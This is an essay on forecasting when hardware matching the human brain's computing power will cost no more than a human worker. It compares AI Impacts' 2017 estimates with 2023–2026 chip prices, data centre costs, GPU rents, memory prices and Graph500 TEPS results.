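An employer pays a worker by the hour but pays for a computer up front. To compare the two, AI Impacts assumes that computing hardware lasts about three years, or 26,280 hours. At $100 an hour, a human would cost $2.6 million over that time, so hardware bought for that amount costs as much per hour as the human. This price is M in the condition for human-level hardware. AI Impacts divides its estimate of the brain's computing power, 10¹⁶ to 3.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, by M. By this reckoning, hardware matches the brain per dollar once a dollar buys between 4 × 10⁹ and 1.3 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s.

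### The human's price

A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year and, at $100 an hour, earns $600,000 over three years. A machine that runs without a break for three years works 26,280 hours and does the work of 4.4 full-time employees, whose pay comes to $2.6 million. If the machine replaces only one employee and sits idle the rest of the time, it is worth at most $600,000 to the employer. The $2.6 million figure is probably the better benchmark, because a company that doesn't need its hardware at night can rent it to someone who does.

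The three-year life is also open to question. In a June 2026 costing of AI data centres, analysts at the research firm Bernstein spread the cost over six years (卜, *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*). A six-year life would double the budget to $5.3 million.

Most people earn far less than $100 an hour. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) used a threshold of $25. They wrote for a contest whose organisers defined artificial general intelligence as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 16% chance that running such a system would cost less than $25 an hour by 2043, provided that the necessary algorithms and learning methods existed. Their estimate is low mainly because they assumed that a brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s and judged the hardware of 2023 to be about five orders of magnitude less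 cost-efficient than a brain. A wage of $100 would have narrowed that gap only by a factor of four.

The literal cost of running a brain is the cost of its energy. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, which Bernstein's analysts consider a high price, the brain's 20 watts cost 0.3 cents an hour, or $79 over three years. If feeding the whole person costs $10 a day, the three-year total is about $11,000. But an employer comparing a machine with a worker pays for the worker's time, so these figures are poor benchmarks for a forecast about jobs.

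On the energy reading, the brain's food should be compared with the machine's electricity alone, without its purchase price, because nobody buys a brain. Nvidia's newest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is a rack of 72 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that run most AI) that draws 220 kilowatts. According to Bernstein, it performs 2.52 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s on 8-bit numbers. A share of the rack that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, therefore draws about 90 watts. If Bernstein's figure assumes that half the numbers the chip multiplies are zeros it can skip, as chipmakers' figures often do, the share draws about 175 watts, which is still only about nine times as much power as the brain uses.

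A smaller budget delays the crossing, because buyers have to wait for hardware to become cheaper. The length of the delay depends on how fast price-performance improves. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, found that the price-performance of AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025 grew by about 49% a year. In an earlier study, it found that the price-performance of GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 doubled every 2.46 years. The table gives the delay at each rate, relative to a budget of $2.6 million.

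| Benchmark for the human's cost | Hardware budget for three years | Delay at 49% a year | Delay at a doubling every 2.46 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 an hour, day and night | $2.6 million | none | none |
| $50 an hour, day and night | $1.3 million | 2 years | 2 years |
| $25 an hour, day and night | $660,000 | 3 years | 5 years |
| $100 an hour, 2,000 hours a year | $600,000 | 4 years | 5 years |
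| $25 an hour, 2,000 hours a year | $150,000 | 7 years | 10 years |
| Food at $10 a day | $11,000 | 14 years | 19 years |
| Moravec's machine | $1,000 | 20 years | 28 years |
| Electricity for 20 watts | $79 | 26 years | 37 years |

Different assumptions about wages and working hours therefore change the estimated date by a decade at most. Using Moravec's price of $1,000 changes it much more. Grace expected someone to build a human-level system by the time its hardware cost about $1 million, because a computer that lasts three years and replaces a person paid $50 an hour is worth about that much. The price would take another 12 years to fall to $1,000 at the rate Grace assumed, a factor of ten every four years. It would take 17 years if performance per dollar grew 49% a year, and almost 25 if it doubled every 2.46 years.

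Moravec used a low price because he thought it unlikely that anyone would waste a machine worth tens of millions of dollars on work any human can do, when it could be solving physical and mathematical problems that nothing else can solve. He concluded that machines with human-like performance would make economic sense only once they cost less than humans.

Grace objects that $1,000 is far below the cost of a human. A $1,000 machine that works 40 hours a week for three years costs 16 cents an hour, and it could earn at least several hundred times as much. Employers would profit from buying it long before its price fell that low. Grace's price is the right kind of benchmark for the crossing as defined here, which requires only that the hardware cost no more than the human. Moravec raises a separate difficulty, which is that employers have to outbid other users of the hardware, who may be willing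 to pay more than a human's wage.

### What buyers got for a dollar from 2023 to 2025

Epoch AI estimated how many units of 24 AI chips were sold in each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, what the buyers paid and how fast each chip runs at its peak. For each quarter, it divided the combined speed of all the chips by the money spent on them:

price-performance = Σ (speed of chip i × units of chip i) / Σ (price of chip i × units of chip i).

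Widely sold chips therefore count for more than rare ones, and the result is what the average dollar bought rather than the best deal on the market.

Epoch AI measures speed in bit-operations per second, which is operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 1.6 × 10¹⁶, as does a chip that performs 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers. This measure prevents chips from appearing to improve merely because their users switch to shorter numbers.

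In constant 2025 dollars, the average dollar bought about 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second in the first quarter of 2023 and about 1.4 × 10¹² in the last quarter of 2025. Epoch AI's fitted growth rate is 49% a year (90% interval: 36% to 66%), or a doubling every 1.7 years. Without adjusting for inflation, the rate is 45%. The two end points alone give about 40% a year. The fitted rate is higher partly because price-performance, calculated from Epoch AI's quarterly sales figures, dipped by about 6% after the first quarter of 2023.

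Price-performance grew unevenly. It rose by only 6% a year until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300. The next table covers the last quarter of 2025 and compares each chip's price-performance with that of the H100, the main chip of Nvidia's previous generation.

| Chip | Maker | Performance per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) | Share of spending |
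|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | Nvidia | 1.00 | 1% |
| GB200 | Nvidia | 1.76 | 26% |
| GB300 | Nvidia | 2.33 | 53% |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | 4.38 | 2% |
| TPU v6e | Google | 5.88 | 3% |
| All others | various | 2.42 | 15% |

The H100's price fell only from $30,000 to $26,000 over the three years. Most of the growth came from new chips, whose speed rose by a larger factor than their price. In 2025 dollars, a GB300 costs about 5.5 times what Nvidia's P100 cost at its launch in 2016, but it is roughly 200 times as fast, which makes it 37 times as cost-effective. Over nine years, this also comes to about 49% a year, so the faster growth after 2024 looks less like a departure from the earlier trend.

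Google's and Amazon's chips score highly partly because Epoch AI prices them differently. For Nvidia's chips, it uses the price customers pay, which includes Nvidia's relatively high profit margin. Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centres, so Epoch AI uses what they pay the manufacturers, which is less than an outside buyer would pay. For estimating what computation costs to produce, though, the Google figure may be more accurate than the average.

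The 2025 average converts to 1.75 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s per dollar with 8-bit numbers, or about 9 × 10¹⁰ with 16-bit numbers. The 16-bit figure is nine times that of the V100 in Carlsmith's comparison and about three times the upper end of the range that AI Impacts gave for cheap hardware in 2017 (3 × 10⁸ to 3 × 10¹⁰).

### Slower trends in the past

Forecasters working before 2023 had less encouraging data. The earlier Epoch AI study of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 found that price-performance doubled every 2.46 years (95% interval 2.24 to 2.72), or grew about 33% a year. For the 26 GPUs that machine-learning researchers commonly used, it doubled every 2.07 years. Epoch AI suspected that part of this difference came from laboratories buying more expensive chips over time. It considered a doubling time of less than two years or more than three implausible for the period.

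Other measurements varied widely, and much of the variation came from the choice of operation. A 2019 analysis by Asya Bergal found a doubling time of 4.4 years for 32-bit arithmetic on GPUs, 3.0 years for 16-bit arithmetic and 1.8 years for a 16-bit operation that multiplies and adds in one step. This last operation is the most relevant to neural networks. But Epoch AI suspected that Bergal's fastest figure rested on only nine data points, and found no significant difference between 16-bit and 32-bit trends in its own larger dataset.

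The 49% for 2023 to 2025 is therefore not directly comparable with the earlier 33%. The older study used 32-bit speeds, included gaming GPUs and counted each model once regardless of sales. The newer one covers chips made for AI, uses the arithmetic they do best and weights them by sales. It also covers only three years and one change of generation. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected hardware to improve at most about 100-fold in 15 years, mainly because the physics of transistors limits further gains in energy efficiency. That equals about 36% a year, which is the bottom of Epoch AI's interval, so the newer data do not refute their forecast.

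### What the price of a chip leaves out

Peak speed per dollar of chip is an optimistic measure of what a buyer gets, partly because of the number format. The brain estimate in FLOP/s doesn't specify how many bits each number needs. If a synapse stores only about 4.7 bits, as Bartol and colleagues found, short numbers may be enough for much of the computation. Published speeds can also be ambiguous. Bernstein gives a Blackwell rack 7.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s on 8-bit numbers, whereas Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives a GB200 rack the same speed on 4-bit numbers. Bernstein's figure probably counts multiplications by zero that the chip skips, which would make it twice the speed that ordinary calculations can reach.

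A GPU also needs a server, a network, cooling and a building. Bernstein's analysts put the price of a Vera Rubin rack at about $9.1 million, of which its 72 GPUs, at $55,000 each, account for just under $4 million. They estimated that a one-gigawatt data centre, which holds 3,557 of these racks, costs about $47 billion. That is $13.3 million per rack, or 3.4 times the price of the rack's GPUs. If the same ratio held for the chips in Epoch AI's sales data, a dollar spent on a complete data centre in late 2025 would have bought about 5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers.

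Electricity adds only about a sixth to the annual cost of a data centre's equipment and buildings. Bernstein's analysts put a gigawatt data centre's electricity at about $1.3 billion a year, even at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, while the equipment and buildings lose about $7.9 billion of their value each year.

Chips also rarely run at full speed. To estimate how much AI output the world's hardware can produce, Epoch AI modelled racks running Kimi K2.6, a language model with a trillion parameters (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour). Language models work in tokens, short pieces of text. To produce each new token, the rack has to read the parameters from memory and then calculate with them. The slower of the two steps sets the pace:

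time = max (time to calculate, time to move data).

A GB200 rack can read 576 terabytes per second, so it needs almost a millisecond to read the model's 500 gigabytes. Serving many users together lets them share each read. In Epoch AI's idealised model, each user sends 8,000 tokens and receives 1,000. For U users, moving the data takes 869 + 0.5 × U milliseconds and calculating takes 1.5 × U. With 200 users, the rack needs 969 milliseconds to move data and 300 to calculate, so its arithmetic circuits are idle more than two-thirds of the time. Calculating takes longer than moving data only above about 870 users.

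Real systems fall further short. Epoch AI fitted its speed estimates to 111 test runs of a closely related model and found that the hardware reached about 65% of its peak arithmetic speed and 30% of its peak memory bandwidth. These losses cut the estimated output of a rack from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens per second. Before the correction, the estimates had overstated the speed of the test runs by a factor of five on average, though by less for the fastest ones. A buyer who assumes full speed can therefore overestimate output by a factor of 1.6 to five or more, depending on how well the work suits the machine.

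Memory could be a much bigger problem. According to *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis, two common types of working memory cost about four and five times as much in early 2026 as a year before. By Bernstein's count, flash storage became 11.3 times more expensive between April 2023 and May 2026. Memory and storage make up about $3.2 million of Bernstein's price for a Vera Rubin rack, compared with about $2 million at past prices. Bernstein also expected high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that sits next to the GPU, to rise from $16.60 per gigabyte to about $53 by 2027.

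At those prices, storing a brain's synapses is expensive. It takes 60 to 600 terabytes, by the rough calculation from Bartol and colleagues' result. That much high-bandwidth memory costs $1 million to $10 million at the 2026 price and $3.2 million to $32 million at the price expected for 2027. At the 2027 price, even the low end exceeds the whole $2.6 million budget. A buyer who has to get the memory as part of complete racks pays more. Bernstein's figures imply about 20.6 terabytes per Vera Rubin rack, so 60 terabytes take three racks, at $27 million. By contrast, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s takes less than a thousandth of one rack.

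Newer hardware does not necessarily help with this. MPAK (2026), in *ИИ-стойка Nvidia Rubin Ultra будет стоить около 21 млн долларов*, reports analysts' estimates of about $4 million for a rack of Blackwell Ultra, the generation of the GB300. A Vera Rubin rack costs 2.3 times as much by Bernstein's estimate and does arithmetic 3.5 times as fast, so it offers about 1.5 times as much arithmetic per dollar. But it has no more high-bandwidth memory than the 20.7 terabytes in a GB300 rack, so a dollar buys less than half as much fast memory as before.

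How much memory adds to the cost depends on the software. Kimi K2.6 fits into 500 gigabytes, less than 1% of the smallest estimate of the storage needed for a brain's synapses. A system like this needs few chips to hold it, so FLOP/s per dollar is a reasonable guide to its cost. A program that copied the brain synapse by synapse would need so much memory that the price of arithmetic would hardly affect the total cost.

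Nvidia says the cost per million tokens on its new Vera Rubin NVL72 racks is about a tenth of the cost on a GB200 rack, according to Hsiao's report *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026). This is a seller's claim, and the improvement it describes is far larger than the gain in arithmetic per dollar. The two can be consistent, since a rack's output also depends on its memory bandwidth, internal network and software.

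The next racks will cost even more. MPAK estimates $21 million for a rack of Rubin Ultra, the planned successor, and Mujtaba (2026), in *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Rack Estimated To Cost $21 Million*, attributes a large part of the expense to memory. In November 2026, rising costs led Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy for its 2028 financial year, as Shilov (2026) reported in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*.

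### Rents in 2026

Using rental prices avoids having to assume how long hardware lasts and how many hours it runs. An hourly rental price is directly comparable to an hourly wage, and it normally includes the cost of the server, the building and the power.

H100 rental prices fell for several years. According to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, an index that combines many kinds of rental fell from $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 to $2.79 in July 2025. One-year contracts, which are cheaper because the customer commits in advance, fell from between $2.70 and $3.40 an hour in early 2023 to between $1.45 and $1.95 in October 2025. Most observers expected H100 prices to keep falling as the more efficient Blackwell chips arrived.

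Instead, SemiAnalysis found that the typical one-year H100 contract rose almost 40%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. By then, providers had no H100s left to rent without a contract. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September, and some renewed contracts on two- or three-year-old chips at the original price. The combined index barely moved over the same months, from $2.84 to $2.80. SemiAnalysis says providers change their advertised prices only occasionally, so these prices tend to lag the contract market.

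On 16 October 2026, an index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). By 28 November, an H100 rented for $2.95 an hour (EconoTimes, *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*, 2026). At that price, $100 an hour pays for 33 H100s.

Rents for newer chips have risen much faster. Сизов (2026), in *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*, cites three estimates of the rent for a Blackwell B200 in early December. The data firm Ornn put it at $8.92 an hour, up from $6.38 three months earlier. SemiAnalysis put it at $6.62, up from $5.52, and a new S&P index put it at $8.24. The estimates vary widely because most of the data come from smaller cloud companies, while the largest ones do more of their business through private long-term contracts.

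The rents also suggest that customers are paying for memory more than for arithmetic. The H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100 but more and faster memory, and in the EconoTimes figures for late November it cost $6.88, more than twice as much as the H100. The B200 cost $9.52, 3.2 times as much as the H100, for roughly two and a half times the peak speed, so a dollar of rent bought less peak arithmetic on the B200 than on the H100. These figures cover a single week, in which the H200's rent jumped by 14.7%, so the exact ratios may not last.

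By the end of the month, there were signs that rents were falling. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, noted that SpaceX had cut its rent for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11 an hour. New US rules that kept Chinese customers from using advanced chips in foreign data centres had freed some capacity. The firms that publish rent indexes reported a smaller decline. Сизов quotes Ornn's head of markets, who had seen one small drop when the rules took effect and no further decline.

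### How chips can improve while rents rise

Chips can deliver more performance per dollar of purchase price even while rents rise. Epoch AI's figure compares the speed of newly sold chips with their price, so it improves when Nvidia releases a chip whose speed has risen proportionally more than its price. The rent of an H100 is the hourly price of using an existing chip, and it depends on the current supply of computation and demand for it. Part of the contrast also comes from timing, since Epoch AI's sales data end in 2025 and the sharpest rises in rent came in 2026.

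If anyone could buy as many chips as they liked and plug them in the next day, companies would buy chips and rent them out until the rent barely covered the cost, which would keep the two prices close together. In practice, new chips take months to arrive, and data centres need power and buildings. The memory shortage restricted supply further, just as demand grew. According to SemiAnalysis, server makers raised their prices by more than their own costs had risen, and some cloud companies then postponed or abandoned new data centres.

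Renting a chip has become much more expensive than buying one. Сизов reports Ornn's estimate that a B200's rental income covers its purchase price in about nine months. Over the three years that AI Impacts assumes, a customer would therefore pay about four times the price of the chip. Some of that covers the server, the building and the power, but much of it is profit from scarcity. A forecaster who uses rents rather than purchase prices would therefore estimate a cost several times higher for the same chip.

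### Whether useful AI raises the price of its own hardware

SemiAnalysis attributes much of the rise in rents to better AI software. In early 2026, programs that write code and carry out long tasks on their own became much more useful. SemiAnalysis reports that it was using billions of tokens a week, at about $5 per million, and that the time saved was worth far more than the tokens cost. It argues that if such tools return five to ten times what they cost, rents can rise a long way before customers cut back.

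Suppose a new program lets a chip that rents for $3 an hour do work for which an employer would pay a human $100 an hour. Every employer who can get a chip gains $97 an hour, so they bid against one another. As long as there are more such jobs than chips, the rent climbs towards $100. If there are more chips than jobs, some chips go to less valuable work, and the rent stays near what that work is worth.

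This matters for the crossing because the condition M × P × s ≥ B treats price-performance, P, and software efficiency, s, as separate inputs. If better software raises chip rents, an increase in s lowers P. Hardware could then stop being human-level by its rental price while performing as many computations as before. The investor Leopold Aschenbrenner expects self-improving AI to push rents to hundreds of dollars an hour, according to a letter to his fund's backers that Сизов quotes. At $200 an hour, one chip would cost twice as much as the human in AI Impacts' benchmark.

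Purchase prices are less exposed to this effect, but Nvidia can still raise its margin when demand is strong. The cost of making a chip depends least on how useful the software is, though it also rises when AI companies compete for scarce memory.

The main argument against a lasting effect is that high rents attract supply. After an earlier shortage, the H100 index fell from $6.62 to $2.79 in about two years, and most investors expect the present shortage to end the same way, according to Aschenbrenner's letter. Software that needs less computation for each task can also reduce total demand for hardware, unless people find enough new tasks. Phillips (2026) reports in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that the price of AI output fell during the year while rents rose, and that the companies using AI most were slowing their spending fastest.

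Epoch AI, by contrast, estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the number the world's hardware could produce for a model of fixed size was growing only 3.4-fold. The demand figure is less reliable because it rests on totals from Google and from all providers together, which mix small models with large ones. Since small models need less hardware per token, a tenfold rise in tokens may require much less than a tenfold rise in hardware.

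Higher rental prices have so far had little effect on the date of the crossing. If performance per dollar improves 49% a year, the rise in H100 contract prices from $1.70 to $2.35 an hour cancels about ten months of progress, which is small given that the brain estimate is uncertain by several orders of magnitude. If a B200 came to rent for $300 an hour, as Aschenbrenner's forecast allows, the increase would cancel almost nine years of progress.

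## Calculating when the crossing falls

Dating the crossing takes only simple arithmetic once you have an estimate of the brain's computing power, the cost of a human, and the price of hardware and its trend. But these inputs are so uncertain that the widest range AI Impacts calculated in 2017 runs from 1986 to 2116.

### Prices in 2015

In April 2015, Grace estimated that one FLOP/s of computing speed cost about 10⁻¹³ dollars an hour and applied this price to five published estimates of the brain's computation. The dates in the table assume that hardware becomes ten times cheaper every four years and that a human costs $100 an hour.

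| Brain estimate | FLOP/s | Cost per hour in 2015 | Cost reaches $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 3 × 10¹³ | $3 | 2009 |
| Kurzweil | 10¹⁶ | $1,000 | 2019 |
| Emulation of spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | $100,000 | 2027 |
| Emulation of the electrical activity inside neurons | 10²² | $1 billion | 2043 |
| Emulation that includes the metabolome | 10²⁵ | $1 trillion | 2055 |

The three emulation estimates come from Sandberg and Bostrom and cover the levels of detail that participants in their workshop considered most plausible. Each tenfold change in the brain estimate moves the date by four years, so estimates that differ by a factor of more than 10¹¹ give dates only 46 years apart.

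The choice of price trend can matter almost as much. Sandberg and Bostrom forecast when $1 million would buy enough hardware. For the network of spiking neurons, they gave 2019 if supercomputer prices kept to their trend and 2042 if ordinary computer prices did. For the metabolome, the dates were 2044 and 2087.

Grace's assumed rate has held up fairly well for chips. AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* put the 2015 price of one FLOP/s at $3 × 10⁻⁹. By Epoch AI's figures, the average buyer of AI chips in late 2025 paid about $1.1 × 10⁻¹¹, about 260 times less, which is a tenfold drop every 4.4 years. Part of the drop comes from counting 16-bit operations, which need less circuitry than the longer formats normally used to rate computers in 2015.

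The same page assumes that a brain holds 10 to 100 terabytes, and that much storage cost $300 to $3,000 in 2015. But this is the price of slow storage such as disks, which can't supply a processor with data fast enough. Enough fast memory for a brain's synapses costs at least $1 million at 2026 prices.

### AI Impacts' formula

AI Impacts put the calculation into a formula. Let H be the price-performance that human-level hardware requires, C the price-performance of hardware on sale, and R the factor by which C grows each year. After T years hardware offers C × R^T, so the crossing comes when

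C × R^T = H, or T = log (H/C) / log R.

A negative T means that the crossing is in the past.

For 2017, H ranged from 4 × 10⁹ to 1.3 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s per dollar, and C from 3 × 10⁸ to 3 × 10¹⁰. R ranged from 1.16 to 1.78, or from a factor of ten every 16 years to a factor of ten every four years. The earliest date comes from the lowest H and the highest C, which imply that 2017 hardware already provided 7.5 times the FLOP/s per dollar required. The latest comes from the highest H and the lowest C, which imply that the hardware was 433 times too expensive. With R = 1.16, T is −14 years in the first case and 41 years in the second.

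AI Impacts used the slow growth rate at both ends. This gives the widest possible range, because slower growth puts the crossing further from the present, whether in the past or the future. At the fast rate, the same values of H and C give −3.5 to 10.5 years from the end of 2017, which narrows the range from 2004–2058 to 2014–2028. The fast rate also suits the early end better, because that end depends on how prices fell before 2017, and AI Impacts describes the fast rate as the longer-term historical trend.

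The hundredfold range for C makes the latest date even later. But a buyer who wants as much computation as a brain performs will look for cheap hardware, and with the highest C the latest date is 10 years away even with slow growth. The V100, at about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar, may be a fairer choice for 2017. It gives −6 to 17 years with slow growth and −2 to 4 years with fast growth.

Combining the extremes of three ranges exaggerates the uncertainty, so AI Impacts repeated the calculation with a probability distribution for each input. This gave −14 to 22 years with the same range for H, and −31 to 99 years with a much wider one. The chance that the crossing had already happened was around 20% to 40%. AI Impacts then weighted the narrower estimates of H at 60% and the wider ones at 40%, which gave a 30% chance that the crossing had already happened, a 45% chance that it would come by 2040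 and a 25% chance that it would come later.

The weights are judgement calls, but they have little effect on the 30%. If one calculation gave 20% and the other 40%, the weighted average would be 28% or 32%, depending on which had the larger weight. A greater weakness is that the narrower range for H comes from a single method, converting TEPS into FLOP/s, and AI Impacts says the range doesn't account for doubts about the method's reliability.

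### The formula with prices from the end of 2025

Newer prices move the result a long way. The following figures are a recalculation and not AI Impacts' own. They keep the narrower range for H and take C and R from Epoch AI's sales data: about 8.8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar at the end of 2025, counting 16-bit operations, and growth of 49% a year. The low and high ends of H give

T = log (0.4/8.8) / log 1.49 ≈ −8 years

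T = log (13/8.8) / log 1.49 ≈ 1 year.

The crossing then falls between early 2018 and the end of 2026. The next table shows how the result changes with the number format and the cost of the equipment around the chip. The last row uses the ratio of total data centre cost to chip cost in Bernstein's estimates.

| What the buyer pays for | FLOP/s per dollar | Brain at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s | Brain at 3.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
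|---|---|---|---|
| Chips alone, 8-bit numbers | 1.75 × 10¹¹ | 9 years before the end of 2025 | 1 year before |
| Chips alone, 16-bit numbers | 8.8 × 10¹⁰ | 8 years before | 1 year after |
| A system at twice the cost of its chips, 16-bit | 4.4 × 10¹⁰ | 6 years before | 3 years after |
| A data centre at 3.4 times the cost of its chips, 16-bit | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ | 5 years before | 4 years after |

The early dates come from extending a growth rate measured in 2023–2025 backwards, but data on an actual product support them. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list a server with eight V100s, launched in about 2017, at 5.5 × 10⁹ FLOP/s per 2023 dollar. That is more than the 4 × 10⁹ needed to match a brain of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, so if this estimate is right, the crossing had happened by about 2017 even for a complete server.

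The late dates depend less on the growth rate than they did in 2017, because the remaining gap is small. If price-performance doubles every 2.46 years, as it did for GPUs between 2006 and 2021, the last gap in the 16-bit row takes 1.4 years to close instead of one year.

### What a brain costs to rent

Rental prices lead to a more cautious estimate. In mid-October 2026 an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour, and its peak speed is about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. A hundred dollars an hour therefore pays for 36 chips, or 3.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Spending the equivalent $2.6 million on chips at late-2025 prices buys 2.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, about six times as much. The rental figure is lower because rent covers more than the chip and because the H100 is older than most chips sold in 2025.

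Both amounts fall inside AI Impacts' range for the brain, so the choice between them greatly affects the chance that the crossing has already happened. If all values in that range are equally likely on a logarithmic scale, that chance is 37% using rental prices and 89% using chip prices.

The next table shows the cost of matching the brain at October rental prices, using a wider set of brain estimates. The dates assume that rental prices fall as fast as chips improve, which did not happen in 2026.

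| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | Rent per hour | Rent reaches $100 at 49% a year | Rent reaches $100 at a doubling every 2.46 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | $0.03 | past | past |
| 10¹⁴ | $0.27 | past | past |
| 10¹⁵ | $2.74 | past | past |
| 10¹⁶ | $27 | past | past |
| 10¹⁷ | $274 | 2029 | 2030 |
| 10¹⁸ | $2,740 | 2035 | 2038 |
| 10¹⁹ | $27,400 | 2040 | 2046 |
| 10²⁰ | $274,000 | 2046 | 2054 |
| 10²¹ | $2.7 million | 2052 | 2063 |

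At Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain, hardware that can do that much arithmetic costs 36 times less than the human. It would still be cheaper, at about $14 an hour, if the human cost only $25 an hour and the chips ran at a fifth of their peak speed.

Memory is a bigger obstacle, because enough H100s to hold a brain's synapses would cost about $2,000 to $21,000 an hour. The crossing has therefore not happened for software that copies the brain synapse by synapse. The table applies to software that needs as much arithmetic as a brain but much less memory.

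### Dividing the probability again

Carlsmith's probabilities can replace AI Impacts' range for the brain. Rounded, they give a 50% chance that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough for the brain's tasks and a 10% chance that those tasks need more than 10²¹. Spreading the remaining 40% evenly over the six orders of magnitude in between gives 6.7% for each. The even spread is an added assumption.

At rental prices, the budget buys enough computing power to match any brain estimate up to 3.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, which is 1.56 orders of magnitude above 10¹⁵. The chance that the crossing has already happened is therefore 50% + 1.56 × 6.7%, or about 60%. If computing power per dollar grows 49% a year, the same budget will buy about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s by the end of 2040, which raises the chance of a crossing by then by another 16 percentage points. The table gives the results for other prices at the same growth rate.

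| Basis | Already past | By 2040 | After 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2017 | 30% | 45% | 25% |
| H100 rents, October 2026 | 60% | 16% | 23% |
| Chip prices, late 2025 | 66% | 17% | 17% |
| Whole data centre at a fifth of peak speed, late 2025 | 58% | 17% | 25% |

The second row does not add up to 100% because of rounding. If price-performance doubles every 2.46 years instead, the figures for rent become 60%, 12% and 28%.

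The chance that the crossing has already happened barely changes with the price of hardware, because half of the probability is at or below 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and the rest is spread thinly. The result is more sensitive to Carlsmith's judgement about 10¹⁵, and to the assumption that the 40% between 10¹⁵ and 10²¹ is spread evenly. If that 40% were all close to 10²¹, the chance of a past crossing would drop to one half, and if it were all just above 10¹⁵, the chance would rise to 90%.

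### Pricing communication instead of arithmetic

AI Impacts first estimated its range for the brain in TEPS, a measure of how fast a computer moves information internally, and then converted it to FLOP/s. Using the price of TEPS directly avoids that conversion.

In 2015, AI Impacts' *The cost of TEPS* estimated the hourly cost of TEPS on Sequoia, the record holder. The machine cost $250 million, or $5,704 an hour over five years, and used about $395 of electricity an hour at a cheap industrial rate. It performed 23,751 billion TEPS, so a billion TEPS cost $0.26 an hour. The figure for four other supercomputers ranged from $0.09 to $4.75. The highest was for China's Tianhe-2, which had used only 6% of its processor cores in the test, and adjusting for this lowered its figure to $0.30. The figure for an iPad 3 was $0.26, the same as Sequoia's.

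Grace calculated that, at $0.26 an hour per billion TEPS, a brain's 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour. Grace predicted that this price would fall to $100 an hour in seven to fourteen years, or between 2022 and 2029. The benchmark was too new to have its own price trend, so AI Impacts assumed that TEPS would get cheaper as fast as FLOP/s, since leading supercomputers all had similar ratios of TEPS to FLOP/s.

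The Graph500 list ranks computers by this benchmark. In November 2025, NVIDIA took first place with 4.1 × 10¹⁴ TEPS, 17 times Sequoia's score and well inside the range for the brain. The run used 8,192 H100s in a commercial data centre in Dallas owned by the cloud company CoreWeave. RIKEN's *Results of the World Supercomputer Rankings for “Fugaku” (November 2025)* (2025) lists Fugaku second. Fugaku had led the June 2025 list with 2.0 × 10¹⁴ TEPS.

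At $2.74 per chip per hour, the winning cluster would rent for about $22,400 an hour, or 5.5 cents per billion TEPS. At that rate, renting hardware that matches a brain's TEPS would cost about $1,000 to $35,000 an hour. By Grace's forecast, the low end should have reached $100 in 2022, but in late 2026 it is still ten times that. The price has fallen about fivefold since 2015. If it had fallen tenfold every four years, it would have dropped about 700-fold.

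This comparison is somewhat unfair to the forecast, because the 2015 price covered only hardware and electricity. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the price of a server with eight H100s at $349,000. If 1,024 of these servers last five years and use electricity at the 2015 rate, a billion TEPS costs about 2.1 cents an hour, and matching a brain costs $380 to $14,000 an hour. On these assumptions, the price has fallen 12-fold in just over ten years. If it keeps falling at that pace, the low end reaches $100 an hour in about 2031 and the high end in about 2046. Fugaku is more expensive. It cost about $1 billion, so its hardware alone comes to 11 cents an hour per billion TEPS.

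Some of the improvement comes from software. The June 2025 list includes two other clusters of H100s, which scored 94 billion and 248 billion TEPS per server, while the November winner scored 400 billion with the same chip. NVIDIA credits new software that lets the GPUs send messages to one another without going through a CPU. Better software could therefore keep lowering the price of TEPS without new hardware.

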